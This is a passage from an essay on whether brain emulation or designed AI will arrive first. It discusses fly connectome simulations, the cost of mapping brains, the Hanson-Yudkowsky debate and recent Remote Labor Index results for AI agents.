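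His best evidence is a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from its connectome in 2024. As Mineault explains, they gave every neuron the same settings, took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the map, and adjusted a single overall constant by trial and error. They left out nearly all the chemistry that Jones considers essential. Even so, according to Schons, stimulating the neurons that taste sugar produced activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming.

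The success has limits. The modelers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding. Mineault also notes that wiring varies little from fly to fly and drives much of their behavior, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its own connections, so it can't form memories. Jones had said an em would need this ability.

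In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of a male fly, made with the research institute HHMI Janelia. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). It also includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modelers can trace signals from the brain toward the body. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome made the connectome almost irrelevant.

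Work on mammals is much further behind. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, but in a similar piece of human cortex they have fully checked only 104 neurons. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The team guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. Computers can evidently run a simulation of roughly the right size, but nobody has the data to make it a copy of a person.

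Scanning a brain is probably easier than working out from the scan how its cells behaved. Researchers can take as long as they like to scan dead tissue, but they can't record every cell in a living mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future. Modelers will have to infer from a dead cell's shape and chemistry how it handled signals when it was alive. Hanson's plan depends on that inference, which no one can yet make reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues also say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Hanson's decoupling argument is a reason to expect that most details are dispensable, but it isn't a way to identify the ones that matter.

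The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human checking alone would add $7 billion to $21 billion to the cost of a mouse connectome, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. Part of the saving comes from PATHFINDER, a Google AI program that traces neurons and reduces human checking about eightyfold. Brain emulation therefore already relies on designed AI.

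Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His figures are a bit hard to reconcile, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. Even his latest date falls just within Hanson's century. Schons discussed the problem with more than 50 researchers, which partly makes up for the lack of specialist opinion Alexander complained about, though he also hopes to attract people and money to the field.

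Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, so Schons thinks the first human emulations, which he expects by the late 2040s, will be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. These would not quite be ems, which Hanson considers valuable because they are copies of people who already know how to work. A generic brain might have to learn everything from the beginning. To build one, researchers would also have to work out what many brains have in common, which is the task that Hanson compared to making sense of tangled object code.

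## Whether designed AI must be slow and piecemeal

Airplanes came before any useful mechanical bird because flight depends on a few principles, which a small team could find and build a machine around. If intelligence also depends on a few principles, people could find them and design an AI long before anyone can copy a brain. Hanson doubts that it does. He thinks a mind works well because it contains a huge number of specific, useful tools, which somebody has to collect a few at a time.

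Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, when they wrote for the same blog, and again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both exchanges. They argued mostly about whether a single AI might improve itself fast enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that they disagreed only "modestly" about whether emulation or designed AI would succeed first. He expected emulation in two to six decades (between 2028 and 2068), and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that designed AI was many decades away.

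### Cities and cars

At Jane Street, Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city is powerful because so many people there do so many particular things, and nobody can point to one feature that makes it better than other cities. He asked the audience to imagine planners building a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes. He predicted that few people would move there, because a better layout can't make up for everything the old city already contains. Similarly, he thought a mind's power comes mostly from its content (its stock of knowledge, routines and strategies) rather than its architecture (its general design).

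Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a function and a limited number of major parts. He had looked over what cognitive scientists already understood and guessed that about ten more insights would be enough, each roughly as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted this was one of his more intuitive estimates.

His somewhat harder evidence came from the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk. Its genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain, so the plan for a brain can't be very long. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and their ancestors separated from ours only about five million years ago, which left evolution little time to add complicated machinery. Yet chimpanzees don't do science. Hanson answered that people pulled ahead because language let them pass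 on what they learned and accumulate culture. He added that chimpanzees can't hold even simple jobs because they won't take orders, not because they are too stupid.

The genome argument is good evidence that a brain starts from a compact design, but not that an adult mind is compact. A newborn needs about twenty years of absorbing other people's knowledge before it can do a job. Both men could therefore be right about the brain, if it is a fairly simple learner that takes in an enormous amount of content. They would still disagree about how soon engineers could build such a learner and how it would get the content.

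Hanson expected both to be slow because economists have found that most gains from innovation come from many small improvements, such as those that gradually made locomotives faster and more efficient. In notes of a conversation published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016), he compares the parts of intelligence to industries. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy, and he expected an insight in one area of intelligence to be similarly limited.

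Yudkowsky's 2008 post "Surprised by Brains" is a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and are now arguing about the first humans. The skeptic has only seen complex designs take hundreds of thousands of years and a vast number of real-world tests, and doubts that brains are any more efficient than natural selection. The believer thinks brains can judge designs nobody has tried, and makes the bold but still far too cautious prediction that they will one day design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. The story is a fair warning against extrapolating from twenty years of slow AI research, since a new method can make the old pace irrelevant, but it isn't evidence that AI researchers have found such a method.

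Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's habit of calling some comparisons deep and others superficial. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he pointed out that a hammer is a weight to someone packing a toolbox and a conductor to someone in a thunderstorm, and each description suits its purpose. He preferred to forecast machine minds using categories that economists had tested for decades. Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that someone still has to explain why a category fits. One person may expect hemlock to kill Socrates because it has killed others, and another because they know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky wanted AI forecasts to rest on the second kind of knowledge, an understanding of the underlying mechanism.

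Hanson cited farming and industry as precedents, and Yudkowsky explained why AI was different. They had taken opposite roles a year earlier, when Yudkowsky cited cars and sonar and Hanson explained why brains were different. Neither set of precedents settles much without an account of what makes a mind hard to build.

### Brains and their cells

Hanson gives such an account in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. The makers of an em have to model only cells, and if cells are simple, the makers can also use coarser scans and smaller computers. So Hanson thinks the relative difficulty of the two routes depends mainly on whether cells or whole brains are easier to model, and he bets that cells are. Each cell's contribution seems pretty simple in the parts of the brain that people have managed to emulate, such as those that handle the first stages of sight and sound. A whole brain, by contrast,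 does a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple program can do each one, a program that does them all may have to be complicated.

Hanson argues that people who expect designed AI first must think engineers will soon find a far simpler design for a mind than evolution did. Evolution searched extensively for variations on the brain that needed fewer resources, but those that were too simple lost the intelligence.

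Kokotajlo has an answer to this, although he wasn't writing about Hanson. Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level AI, evolution wouldn't have produced one. It would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, and an animal that needed ten times as much experience would probably die before it finished learning. Evolution would instead favor a small brain full of instincts and shortcuts. Developing these takes little extra testing, because evolution tests millions of individuals anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may not contribute to ability at all, since an animal without built-in drives could be very clever but might leave no offspring. Brains would look complicated whether or not a simple design works, so their complexity is almost no evidence that designed AI is hard.

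Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who names something brains do and machines can't must also show that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after their networks are big enough. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, for instance, but AI may not need to match them. Airplanes work fine even though a bird that wasted as much energy would soon die. He accepts that someone could still make a good argument from slow learning, because a machine that learned slowly while running a company would make a lot of expensive mistakes.

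This removes one of Hanson's reasons for thinking designed AI is hard, but doesn't address his claim that cells are simple. A commenter on Hanson's post who had worked in a lab that simulated biological neural networks disputed that claim. The lab considered a network easier to model than a single detailed neuron, because a network can run on a simple rule for strengthening connections, while a real neuron has complicated electrochemistry. Hanson could fairly reply that a network built on such a rule won't behave like anyone's brain, but designed AI doesn't have to.

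### What an unfinished copy is worth

The two routes also differ in how people pay for them. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that an almost correct emulation doesn't work at all, while a correct one works as well as the person it copies. Yudkowsky compared an almost correct emulation to dialing 90 percent of his phone number. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson had predicted that most emulation companies would fail within ten years because few investors put up with a decade of losses.

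Designed AI has no such threshold, especially on Hanson's view. If intelligence is a large collection of separate tools, a company can sell each tool when it is ready and use the money to develop the next one, so piecemeal progress can fund itself even if it is slow.

Hanson expected the builders of the first em to try shortcuts, check that the em stayed sane, and so cut its running costs by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that "suggesting a whole-bird emulation is one thing", but that it is a much stronger claim to say people could make the emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it flies. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. That follows from his decoupling argument, but people who work out which details a brain can do without will have learned a good deal about how it works.

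Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought ems would soon lead to designed AI. A researcher's em could run a thousand times faster than a person, split into a million copies and experiment on working emulated brains. Hanson still expected the remaining problems to be very hard, although he allowed that such a rich society might solve them.

### Forty-one percent

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human judges counted an agent's work as a success only if it was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

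Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

At the pace behind Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries, AI would have covered at most 7 percent of the distance to human level between 2012 and 2026, and about half a percent in the thirteen months when the index rose by almost 39 points. Index points don't translate directly into shares of that distance, since AI presumably completed the easiest projects first and the last ones may be very hard. But no reasonable conversion makes the forecast plausible. Designed AI would need another two centuries only if progress soon stopped almost completely.

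Emulation has also fallen behind at least the early end of Hanson's 2008 schedule. With 2028 just over a year away, nobody has fully emulated a worm.

Still, no kind of machine, including designed AI, has yet displaced people from almost all jobs. Fable 5.2 failed on almost three projects in five, and a client who has to check every result and redo more than half of them still needs a professional. The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Each has a written brief and a finished product, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with the client or cooperating in a team. The index also covers only remote work, which excludes jobs like nursing and plumbing.

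### Networks that nobody fully understands

The systems behind these scores are neural networks, which fit neither man's expectations very well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Their description left out the great variety of cells in real brains. As Yudkowsky expected, engineers kept the idea of many simple connected units but copied no particular brain, much as the Wrights took at most a principle of control from birds.

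He also concluded from history that people understand a phenomenon by the time they reproduce it, but neural networks are a large exception. Their makers understand the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts its data well, but they can't explain in much detail how the finished network writes a working program.

In his 2008 post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky recalled a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad, partly because you can't predict what it will do. He added that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. The post lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that two of them, duplicating a brain from scans and evolving one in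 a computer, would work eventually. He did not say this about running the best neural networks on as much computing power as a brain uses, which is the closest of the five to what engineers actually did.

Yudkowsky later admitted part of the mistake. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had argued in the debate. He counted this against Hanson, who had expected even less from simple designs. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought its approach could go. He had also badly underestimated the computing power involved. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind about as smart as a human.

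Hanson was more accurate about computing. In 2011 he wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that the abilities of future machines would come mainly from content and computing power. That describes the next fifteen years well. But in December 2008 he had dismissed an approach close to the one used for large language models, writing that the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy".

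Hanson could answer that the data was hardly raw, since language models learn from a large share of what people have written. He had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". He was right that content mattered but wrong about how long it would take to collect, perhaps because he had in mind projects like Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. People had already slowly built up the content in libraries and on the internet, and a network could absorb much of it in months.

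Training also undermines the comparison between cells and brains. The makers of designed AI had to find a training procedure, which then produced most of the algorithms, whereas Hanson assumed they would have to find algorithms themselves to replace everything useful a brain does. A trained network may be as tangled as Hanson thinks a mind must be, but its makers could build it without untangling it first.

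### Hanson's 80 percent

Hanson has a second defense, which doesn't require ems to come first. In a later blog post, he put the chance that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide at 80 percent, up from at least 5 percent, and offered to bet at even odds. Alexander quotes the earlier figure as 10 percent.

He called the 80 percent estimate unconditional, but the claim he offered to bet on starts from the time when ems are as cheap as the median human worker. Within D doublings of the world economy after that, he expects a period in which ems earn more than a share X of world income and the book is a useful guide to their world. He left D and X unspecified. The estimate is therefore conditional on cheap ems arriving at some point, and it doesn't cover when they will arrive or whether designed AI will have taken most jobs by then.

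Hanson reasons that old technologies often survive alongside new ones. Asphalt carries nearly all road traffic and air-conditioning cools nearly all large buildings in rich, hot countries, but people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. A new technology takes over completely only when its advantage is large compared with the variety of uses. Mental work is extremely varied, and Hanson thinks computers are taking over so much of it largely because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they could take back many of the jobs that people had lost, especially since he considers the brain's software better integrated than anything programmers write.

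Hanson published this case more than a year before ChatGPT was released. GPT-3 didn't change his guess that emulation was slightly ahead of designed AI.

The argument can hold even if designed AI advances quickly, as long as its abilities stay uneven. A model that can do 40% of freelance projects would leave plenty of work for ems if they were available today. But by the late 2040s, when Schons hopes for the first human emulation, the best models will have had another twenty years to learn to do the rest. Ems would then find work only if designed AI still fell short of skilled human workers in many jobs, or if it cost more to run than an emulated brain.
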